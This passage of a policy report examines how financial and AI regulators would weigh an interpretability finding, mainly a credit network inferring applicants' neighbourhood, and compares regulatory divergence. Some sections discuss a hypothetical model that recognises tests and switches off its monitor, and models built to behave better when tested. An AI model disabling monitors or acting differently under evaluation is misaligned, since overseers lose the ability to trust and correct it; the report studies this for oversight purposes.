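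The file on the network would be more useful for another IAIS recommendation. For certain high-risk uses, IAIS wants insurers to regularly extract and document the inferences their systems make, and the causal relationships these imply, so that people can challenge them. It warns that address, job and shopping habits may together correlate closely with ethnicity or gender, and that programmers may not notice. A SHAP chart of this network would list employer and shopping habits as separate inputs, but it would not show that the network combines them into an estimate of where someone lives.

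In December, the IAIS's *2025 Global Insurance Market Report* (2025) still listed lack of explainability among the risks of AI, because it makes outputs harder to validate and compliance harder to ensure.

### The refused applicant

The 4% figure does not help a refused applicant, who needs to know what happened in their own case. The bank can find out by rerunning that application with the component switched off.

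Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 8%. With the component switched off, one applicant's estimate falls from 9% to 7%, so the bank would have lent. Another applicant's estimate falls from 12% to 9%. The bank would still refuse the second applicant, who is therefore not among the 4%, yet the component accounts for three of the four percentage points by which that applicant exceeded the limit. The 4% therefore understates how often neighbourhood is an important reason for a refusal.

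In the United States, the bank must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. It might argue that it scored each applicant's employer, not the neighbourhood, and give "employer" as the reason. For these two applicants, that reason would arguably be inaccurate, since the network may have used the employer mainly as a clue to where they lived.

The bank would find that argument harder to make in the EU, where the applicant has a right to understand which data the bank used and how, because inferring a neighbourhood from shopping habits is part of the procedure the bank applied. In the UK, the person reviewing the refusal could ignore the neighbourhood and look again at income and debts. The reviewer could learn from the file what to ignore, but a good reviewer might reverse the decision without it.

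### A similar finding in a general-purpose model

The closest equivalent in a general-purpose model is the earlier case of a pattern linked to recognising tests. Suppressing it led the model to switch off its monitor in 40 of 1,000 tasks, also 4%. Suppose the developer found this itself and can explain 60% of the variation in how strongly the model favours leaving the monitor alone.

The partial coverage and the lack of an outside check would matter most to the EU's AI Office. It could use the finding to demand more evidence, but probably not to justify restricting the model.

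These weaknesses would matter less to California's attorney general, who would compare what the developer knew with what it published. The UK's AI Security Institute could treat the finding as a lead and, with enough access, test it on new tasks.

### The results compared

The table gives the finding's likely weight in each case, again inferred from the texts. The last three rows concern the general-purpose model.

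| Who judges the finding | Question | What the finding answers | What is missing | Likely weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank agencies | Is the design sound for lending? | The network infers something its designers withheld | A check by independent experts | Supporting, but optional |
| PRA | How complex is the model, and are its data biased? | There may be bias, which could raise the complexity rating | A repeat by validators, and outcomes with the component off | Supporting |
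| ECB | Are the estimates plausible and the explanations accurate? | Part of the economic rationale | Each key input's contribution, and stability after retraining | Supporting |
| Insurance supervisors following IAIS | Can the insurer explain outcomes and the inferences behind them? | One inference that SHAP could miss | The effect on protected groups | Supporting |
| Refused applicant, US | What were the principal reasons? | Whether neighbourhood can be a reason | A rerun of this application | Decisive if neighbourhood explains much of the shortfall, otherwise beside the point |
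| Refused applicant, EU | What procedure did the bank apply to my data? | The bank inferred a neighbourhood | A rerun, and an account in plain language | Decisive if the bank left out an inference that affected the result |
| Refused applicant, UK | How did the bank decide, and will a person reconsider? | What a reviewer should watch for | A rerun of this application | Supporting |
| EU AI Office | Are the systemic risks acceptable? | The clean test result may be misleading | Outside replication, and the unexplained 40% | Supporting |
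| California attorney general | Did the developer follow its framework and describe the risk honestly? | What the developer knew | A public statement that conflicts with it | Decisive if there is one, otherwise beside the point |
| UK AI Security Institute | How might the model behave outside tests? | Where to look | Access to repeat the experiment | Supporting, with no power to act on it |

The finding is decisive only where it contradicts something the firm has said, such as its reason for a refusal or a public claim about safety. A supervisor weighs it with other evidence and has no fixed threshold. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that explainability is a matter of degree, and that a supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent". Whether 60% is enough would depend on how the bank used the network and who was asking.

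The bank supervisors, IAIS and the EU's Code of Practice would all have the firm judge the finding against the model's purpose, let someone other than the developers challenge it, state its limits and keep monitoring the model. Monitoring is especially important because retraining could move the model's representation of the neighbourhood to different neurons and leave the old switch useless.

Validators in the US and the UK should normally see the file before the bank first uses the network, whereas an ECB inspector might see it afterwards, and an applicant has no reason to ask for it until the bank has refused the loan. A validator needs the code and the list of neurons, while an applicant needs a sentence such as "We estimated where you live from your employer and shopping, and this raised your risk score." Many banks would be reluctant to send applicants that sentence, so there is good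 reason to require it.

Regulators also disagree about particular methods. IAIS suggests SHAP and LIME as a possible condition for using complex models, and the draft EU rules for medicine factories also name them, but the PRA has told banks that these two methods are likely to mislead. None of these bodies mentions a mechanistic method in those texts, so the bank can't assume that any of them would accept its experiment, though none has warned against it either.

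### What an international standard adds

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification that tries to organize the methods and terms used in explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes approaches that people "can use to comply with regulatory requirements", but the list is not exhaustive, and using a listed method does not prove compliance.

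ISO/IEC defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so an explanation that works for a validator can still be unclear to an applicant. The specification's methods include ablation, which usually means removing part of a system to see what changes. The bank's developers did much the same when they switched off the component, so they could cite an international document that includes their general approach.

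The March 2025 draft of the specification contains a more useful distinction for judging the file. ISO/IEC (2025) separated a rationale, which identifies causes that affected a decision, from a justification, which would be enough to choose that decision, without any assumption about what the system actually used. Suppose the bank's lending policy allows it to refuse anyone who uses more than 90% of their card limit. An applicant uses 95%, but the network refused the loan mainly because of the neighbourhood. "Your card use is too high" is then a true justification but a false rationale. The bank would mislead the applicant by giving it as the network's reason.

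The draft counts both as explanations once someone puts them in terms people can understand. A regulator that asked only for an "explanation" in this sense could therefore receive either.

The draft also defines behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. This is a sensible measure, but a high score can prove little. The file shows that the network still makes the same decision in 96% of cases with the component switched off. An explanation that described this altered network perfectly would therefore score 96% on the test set without ever mentioning neighbourhood.

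### From a finding to audit evidence

Someone still has to decide whether an explanation is good enough to rely on. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation*, guidance from the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, separates whether explanations are appropriate and satisfying to the people who receive them from whether they are faithful to how the model actually works.

The bank needs separate tests for whether a refusal letter is true and whether applicants understand it. It can test whether the letter is true by switching off the component. To test understanding, it could ask 100 applicants whether they understood the letter, but their answers would not show whether it was true.

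*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that researchers have no standard way to measure how stable a credit model's explanations are, and proposes metrics for including stability in model evaluation. The study works with SHAP and similar methods, but the bank could apply the same idea to its component by retraining the network ten times. A supervisor could treat the component as a lasting feature of the bank's approach if it appeared in all ten versions, but if it appeared in only three, the finding would apply to one version of the network and be weak evidence about the next.

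An auditor could use the file more easily if the bank combined practices that regulators already recommend. The PRA wants documentation that lets an independent expert replicate a model's results. IAIS wants logs and records that auditors and supervisors can use to challenge a system's decisions, and suggests that insurers could define the expected outcomes of robustness tests before seeing the results. The bank would keep the exact version of the network, the test applications, the code for switching off the component and a dated prediction of the result. An auditor could then rerun the experiment and compare the number of changed decisions with the 400 the bank reported.

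A safety case goes further. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the bank wants to argue that its network, with the component switched off, no longer treats people differently because of where they live. It would have to support several smaller claims:

- the component really represents neighbourhood;
- the network has no other route to the same information;
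- the switch still works after retraining;
- approval rates no longer differ between neighbourhoods for otherwise similar applicants.

The file is reasonable evidence for the first claim but almost no evidence for the second, because the developers can't explain 40% of the variation in scores. The last claim needs no mechanistic evidence. If it failed, the argument would be seriously weakened, however well the bank understood the model's neurons.

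A developer of a general-purpose model would face a harder version of the same problem. To argue that its model does not deceive its operators, it would have to rule out mechanisms nobody has found. A partial mechanistic account could support one step in that argument, but not the whole argument.

### Should regulators test behaviour instead?

Some critics think regulators should concentrate on claims like the fourth. In a white paper on applying existing model risk guidance to AI, Google, which sells AI services to banks, argued that extensive and ongoing testing of outcomes should be the primary way to satisfy regulators that AI models are sound. Google accepted that explainability helps people understand specific outputs, but thought it might be "less effective or insufficient" for establishing whether a whole model is fit for purpose.

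Google has a commercial interest in this view, but the file partly supports it. An explanation that covers 60% of a network's behaviour can't show that the whole network is sound, whereas a behavioural test covers the whole network, including the parts nobody understands. The bank could compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment histories who live in different places. If it approved 70% of them in one district and 62% in another, it would have evidence of a problem without examining the network's internals. An outsider with the decisions and addresses could do the same. IAIS recommends fairness metrics for high-risk uses and suggests that insurers could use postcode-level population data where the law allows.

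This is probably a better place to start than mechanistic work when looking for unequal treatment in lending. It is cheaper, more people can check it, and it measures the harm directly.

But the comparison would not tell the bank why the rates differed. The applicants might also differ in ways the bank had not measured, such as job security. The file helps separate these explanations, because switching off the component changes the network but not the applicants. It also shows the bank which inputs to examine, which is useful because the network has no address field that a tester could change before rerunning the application.

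Outcome tests can also miss conditions that nobody has simulated. Suppose a large factory closes and the network begins treating its former employees as riskier. The component might then raise the estimated risk of everyone the network places in the same town, including nurses and teachers whose jobs are safe. Test data from better years would not show this, but a validator who knew about the component could simulate such a closure in advance.

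Supervisors can ask for both kinds of evidence. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, examined explainability in greater depth where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors or others. Among other things, FINMA assessed what drives an application's results or how it behaves under different conditions.

The case for examining a model's internals is stronger for general-purpose models, which may distinguish a test from ordinary use, than for a loan network, which has no comparable way to do so. Even for general-purpose models, a mechanistic finding may be most useful for deciding which behavioural tests to run next. In the example, the AI Office would learn more from new tasks that the model did not identify as tests than from a longer report on the original pattern.

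## Whether divergence between regulators weakens or strengthens assurance

A bank that used the loan network in New York, London and Frankfurt would have to present its finding about neighbourhood to three sets of supervisors who expect different evidence. Critics think such differences multiply paperwork and let firms seek out the most lenient supervisor, while defenders hope one supervisor will notice what another missed. Both can be right about the same bank, depending on how the supervisors work and whether they share their findings.

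### The case against divergence

The most common complaint about divergence is its cost. UK Finance's *Identifying and tackling frictions in the UK-US regulatory regimes for global banks* (2023) treats regulatory differences between the two countries, which may arise deliberately, suddenly or by historical accident, as trade barriers. UK Finance is a trade body for banks, which save money when rules match. But the extra work also matters for assurance, because a validator who spends a month rewriting the report of one experiment for three regulators has a month less to repeat the experiment.

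Separate files for each regulator can also contradict each other. In the earlier SHAP example with two correlated inputs, one version gave zero points to the input that the model ignores, and the other gave it 0.8. A bank could send the first chart to its UK supervisor and the second to its EU supervisor. Each would see a defensible explanation and not know that the other had received a conflicting one. A bank that prepares evidence this way gets better at satisfying each supervisor but may learn little about its model.

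A more serious worry is that business, or the rules themselves, will move towards the least strict regime. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, warned in 2024 that regulatory competition can serve as "a tool to deregulate", according to GlobalMarkets' *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel*. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund feared that major countries could undermine international standard-setting by not adopting the Basel Committee's capital rules. Fernando Restoy, who chaired the Financial Stability Institute, called delays unwelcome but said the committee had not yet seen any fundamental departures. All three were discussing how much capital banks hold, and none mentioned explanations of models.

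The evidence that regulators follow one another is stronger than the evidence that banks move. GlobalMarkets reported that the EU and the UK delayed their own capital rules so that their banks would not be at a disadvantage to American ones. Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*, describes a similar pressure in the rules for banks' trading activities, where market risk experts think several minor differences in the US version add up to a stronger incentive to use internal models. Devasabai (2026), in *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*, reported in April that the UK was reviewing the American and European proposals before finishing its own. If regulators also followed one another on explanation rules, the ECB's demand for accurate explanations could weaken without any bank moving.

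In AI governance, the argument over divergence has largely been about American states. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced some of their new laws with a single federal regime. In medicines, the engineers' association ISPE objected that the draft EU rules on AI would create needless barriers because they differed from other countries' rules.

### The case for divergence

The Basel Committee exists to align bank rules, but its *Second report on risk-weighted assets for market risk in the trading book* explains that its standards deliberately leave banks and supervisors some flexibility, partly to suit local practices, and calls some diversity in risk modelling desirable. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies warn in SR 26-2 that shared assumptions, data or methods can make several models within one bank go wrong at once. The same could happen across many banks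 if all their supervisors accepted the same explanation method.

SHAP, on which regulators already disagree, shows how this could happen. If an international agreement had made SHAP the required method in 2020, the Bank of England's researchers could still have run their experiment, but the PRA might have had to persuade every other country in the agreement before it could ask banks for something else.

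Independent checks of AI models have found problems that developers missed. For example, Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise than Anthropic's own tests had suggested. A second team repeating Anthropic's tests might well have got the same result as Anthropic.

All three current federal AI proposals in the US would leave stronger state laws in place. California could then try a requirement before the federal government adopts it, but other states could learn from the trial only if California published results they could compare with their own.

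### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws and each reviewer finds 60 of them. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer finds 60% of the 40 flaws that the first one missed, which is another 24. Together they find 84%:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

Now suppose both reviewers rely on the same tool, and the tool cannot reveal 30 of the flaws. Each still finds 60, but all 60 come from the 70 that the tool can reveal. Each reviewer therefore misses only 10 of those 70, or one in seven. If their errors on these flaws are independent, the share of all flaws that they find together is:

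0.7 × (1 − (1/7)²) ≈ 0.69

| Reviewers | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|
| One who finds 60% | 60% |
| Two who each find 60%, using the same tool | 69% |
| Three who each find 60%, using the same tool | 70% |
| One who finds 60% and one who finds 30%, with independent errors | 72% |
| Two who each find 60%, with independent errors | 84% |

If a tool can detect at most 70% of flaws, even ten regulators who all rely on it cannot find more than that. Differences in method therefore matter more than the number of regulators, and a mediocre reviewer with a different method adds more than a good one with the same tool.

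Reviewers are rarely fully independent in practice, because some flaws are hard for anyone to find. Legal divergence helps only to the extent that it leads reviewers to run different tests. Two regulators with very different rulebooks may miss the same flaw if both read the chart the bank gave them. Two teams under one rulebook could be much more independent if one switched off the neighbourhood component and reran the applications while the other compared approval rates between districts.

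The 84% figure also depends on the reviewers sharing what they find. If supervisors in London and New York each find 60 flaws but don't tell each other, customers in each city are protected from only 60. A second reviewer also adds false objections. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound models, and they do so independently, at least one of the two will object to 19% of them.

### A bank active in the US and the UK

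Suppose an American bank builds a credit model from several hundred decision trees, and its British subsidiary wants to use it too. The subsidiary has permission to calculate its capital requirements with internal models, so SS1/23 applies to it. The PRA lets a subsidiary use the results of its parent group's validation if it can do three things:

- show that the group's framework, and its standards for developing and validating models, are in line with SS1/23;
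- check that the data and assumptions suit the subsidiary's own use of the model;
- make sure the validation was rigorous enough for the importance the model has within the subsidiary alone.

The last condition can make a large difference. If the model covers £2 billion of loans, that might be 0.5% of the group's lending but 40% of the subsidiary's. A light review that suited the group would then be too light for the subsidiary.

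The American bank has a more basic problem, however, because a PRA footnote defines "parent-group" as a UK group. On a plain reading, that excludes a parent in New York. For a ring-fenced bank, which holds a large British group's everyday retail business in a separate company, the term also covers the parts of the group outside the ring fence. The PRA added the clause because banks had asked during its consultation whether subsidiaries could use reviews from elsewhere in their group, and it left the clause unchanged when it amended SS1/23 in April 2026.

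The British subsidiary can still read its parent's work. The closest provision it could use is probably the one on vendors' models. Under that provision, a bank must satisfy itself that someone has validated the model to the bank's standards, and must then monitor the model against the bank's own outcomes. SS1/23 doesn't specify whether a foreign parent counts as a vendor, so the subsidiary would be wise to ask its supervisor.

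By either route, the American file would have to meet British standards. That has probably become harder since April, because SR 26-2 lets the parent compare the model with an older one instead of examining its theory, and place its validators anywhere in the bank. If the parent has done both, the subsidiary will have to assess the model's conceptual soundness itself and find reviewers who don't report to the developers' managers. If the parent has kept its old procedures, which the US agencies still allow, the subsidiary has little to add.

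The UK and the US have also diverged on what they count as a model. When the PRA consulted on SS1/23, several respondents pointed out that its definition was broader than the American one because it included models with qualitative outputs. The PRA kept the broader definition to cover systems such as those that recommend products to customers, and noted that other regulators, including Japan's, had widened theirs too. In 2026 the US agencies narrowed theirs. If the group also uses a language model to summarise applications, the subsidiary should probably list it as a model, but there may be no American validation to consult.

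The PRA intends SS1/23 to apply across a British banking group, including its overseas subsidiaries and branches, alongside any local requirements. So in the PRA's view, a British bank's American subsidiary can't do less just because US guidance is lighter.

The gap is clearer for a foreign bank that serves British customers through a branch, because SS1/23 doesn't apply to such branches. *PS6/25* confirms that the PRA is open to closely integrated international banks operating as either branches or subsidiaries, if they meet its expectations for international banks. The same model, used on the same British borrowers, could therefore need less explanation in a branch than in a subsidiary. Few banks would choose a branch for that reason alone, since the choice affects much more than model validation.

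Most of the 44 banks in a Risk.net study expect supervisors to scrutinise model risk less closely in the US and more closely in Europe, according to the article *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*. *Post-Brexit divergence puts EU subsidiaries on the rack* reports that divergence between the UK and the EU already forces banks either to pay for more staff or to run over-engineered processes at their UK headquarters.

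The American bank has a similar choice. It could validate every model to the PRA's standard, which would give its American customers more protection than their regulators require, or it could leave the extra work to its British subsidiary. The subsidiary's work would be a useful independent check if its team ran its own tests and sent the results back to New York. If the team only rearranged the American file under the PRA's headings, the bank would pay for the extra work without getting an independent check.

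### When banks rate the same borrowers

Regulators have some experience measuring how far different methods disagree. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 large international banks estimated the risk of the same borrowers with their own models. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were, both in the chance of default and in the share of a loan the bank would lose.

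These differences could move the reported capital ratio of some outlying banks by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%, although most banks fell within a narrower range. Suppose two banks each have €10 million of capital and lend to the same borrowers, and the benchmark weights each bank's loans at €100 million. One bank might use a more optimistic model that weights its loans at €83 million, giving a ratio of 12%, and the other a more pessimistic model that weights them at €125 million, giving 8%. Investors might think the first bank was much safer, even though both had the same capital and the same borrowers.

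The Basel Committee's *Second report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets* (2013), a companion exercise on trading, extended the work to more complex positions and again found significant variation.

This is good evidence for the complaint that findings from different methods are hard to compare. But the exercise also made the disagreement visible, because every bank had to assess the same borrowers. National supervisors and banks then used the results to make the estimates more consistent. If only one model had been permitted, all 32 banks would have agreed, and nobody would have learned how uncertain the estimates were.

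The committee couldn't easily tell which banks were right. Most of the borrowers were of a kind that rarely defaults, so the banks had little data on defaults to learn from. The committee suggested this might explain some of the differences.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) now runs a comparison like this every year, which it says helps supervisors identify differences that banks can't justify. In its report on the 2025 exercise, the EBA (2026) found that estimates of default risk had moved closer together in recent years, while estimates of losses after default showed no clear trend. Closer agreement makes banks easier to compare, but it doesn't prove the estimates are more accurate, because banks that copy the average will agree more even if the average is wrong.

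### Accepting one another's laboratory data

Chemical regulators have gone furthest in removing duplicate work. According to the OECD, its Mutual Acceptance of Data system requires participating countries to accept chemical test data from one another's laboratories if the tests followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. Countries outside the OECD can join if they adopt comparable methods and standards.

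The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that all of the organisation's work on chemicals together saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. The acceptance of data is a major part of that work, but the OECD's *Sectoral studies* credits it with the whole sum. According to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, the savings come partly from repeating fewer tests, replacing some tests with computer predictions, and using common formats. An earlier OECD estimate, based on 2006–08 data, was about €177 million a year. The two figures don't show how fast the savings grew, because the later study was also meant to count work on biocides, which the earlier one left out.

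The countries accept each other's data but still make their own decisions. A regulator in Japan can use a Dutch laboratory's result and set a stricter limit than the Dutch authorities did. This preserves much of the benefit of separate judgement and loses fairly little. A second laboratory repeating the same test might catch a contaminated sample or a recording error, but its result would share every weakness in the test itself.

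Interpretability lacks what makes this system work, because there is no agreed procedure for finding out which inputs or neurons caused a decision, and nobody inspects the teams that do this work as authorities inspect chemical laboratories. If a British supervisor had to accept an American bank's SHAP chart, it would be accepting the bank's choice of method as well as its data.

### Three possible remedies

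Suppose a bank has three supervisors, and preparing evidence on its network for one of them takes 100 working days. Work that any supervisor could use, such as running experiments and recording the results, takes 70 of those days, and answering that supervisor's particular questions takes the other 30.

| Arrangement | Days of work | Who judges the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate files | 300 | Three supervisors | Nobody can easily compare the findings |
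| One standard | 100 | Three supervisors using the same method | A flaw that the method can't reveal escapes all three |
| Mutual recognition of approvals | 100 | One supervisor | The bank may choose the most lenient |
| A shared file, judged separately | 160 | Three supervisors, each using its own method | The bank decides what goes into the file |

A single standard would work well for routine matters, such as how a bank records a model's version or the data used to test it. It would be premature for explanation methods because researchers still disagree about which ones to trust, and a standard signed by several countries would be slow to change.

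Mutual recognition of approvals makes sense when two authorities apply similar tests with similar care. The PRA's clause on parent groups is a cautious version of this, limited to groups whose standards the PRA can supervise or influence. Extending the clause to American parents would be hard to justify while American supervisors cannot criticise a bank merely for ignoring their guidance.

The shared file seems the best of these options for interpretability evidence. In the example, it requires 60 more days from the bank than a single standard would, but it lets three supervisors look for different flaws. They could also compare their conclusions. Because they would all have examined the same version of the model, any disagreement would come from their judgement or methods.

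It would work only if supervisors could run new tests as well as read the file. If the bank supplied only finished charts, its choice of tool would limit what all three could find. The bank would have to supply what the tests require, including the network, the test applications and the code for altering the network's internal activity. Data protection law may restrict sending applicants' records abroad, though supervisors could run their tests on the bank's premises. The developer of a general-purpose model would have stronger reasons to resist, because a leaked copy could help a competitor or an attacker.

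The bank would have to keep some evidence separate for each jurisdiction. It couldn't send the same letter to refused applicants in Ohio and Austria, because the applicant in Ohio has a right to the principal reasons for the decision, while the applicant in Austria has a right to an account of the procedure used to reach it. The bank could still check both letters against the same experiments.

### Joint work so far

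Supervisors have begun to build tools together. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) is a prototype that would let financial supervisors examine banks' AI models themselves, checking how transparent, fair and robust they are. The Hub runs it from Hong Kong with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA, and says one reason for the project is the lack of a "common, practical playbook for supervisors". Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reports that the partners planned to work with AI firms and banks over 12 months. They do not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

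Noor would reduce supervisors' dependence on charts that banks choose. The partners don't intend to set definitive standards, and banks will remain responsible for explaining their own models, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025) also notes. That restraint is sensible, because if every supervisor used the prototype as its only test, they would all miss the same problems. The planned tool is meant to show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes in them. The PRA has already warned banks about common methods of identifying which factors influenced a decision.

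The project could be more valuable as a test of explanation methods. The partners could train a credit model to rely on neighbourhood, as in the earlier example, and ask banks and supervisors to explain its decisions without telling them what to look for. This would resemble the Basel Committee's exercise with the 32 banks, except that the organisers would know the right answer. They could record which methods found the dependence on neighbourhood and which pairs of methods both missed it.

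The FCA is also working with Singapore's financial regulator on testing AI, according to QA Financial's *FCA and MAS partner to advance AI testing and regulatory QA standards*.

In November 2024, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore. In their first joint exercise, members tested a general-purpose model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, on whether it invented answers, and in several languages. These were tests of behaviour, but Meta had released the model's weights, so any institute with enough computing power could also have examined its internals. An exercise on an open model deliberately given a tendency to behave better in tests would let each institute try its own method. Some would examine the model's internal activity and others only its answers, and they would then compare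 their findings.
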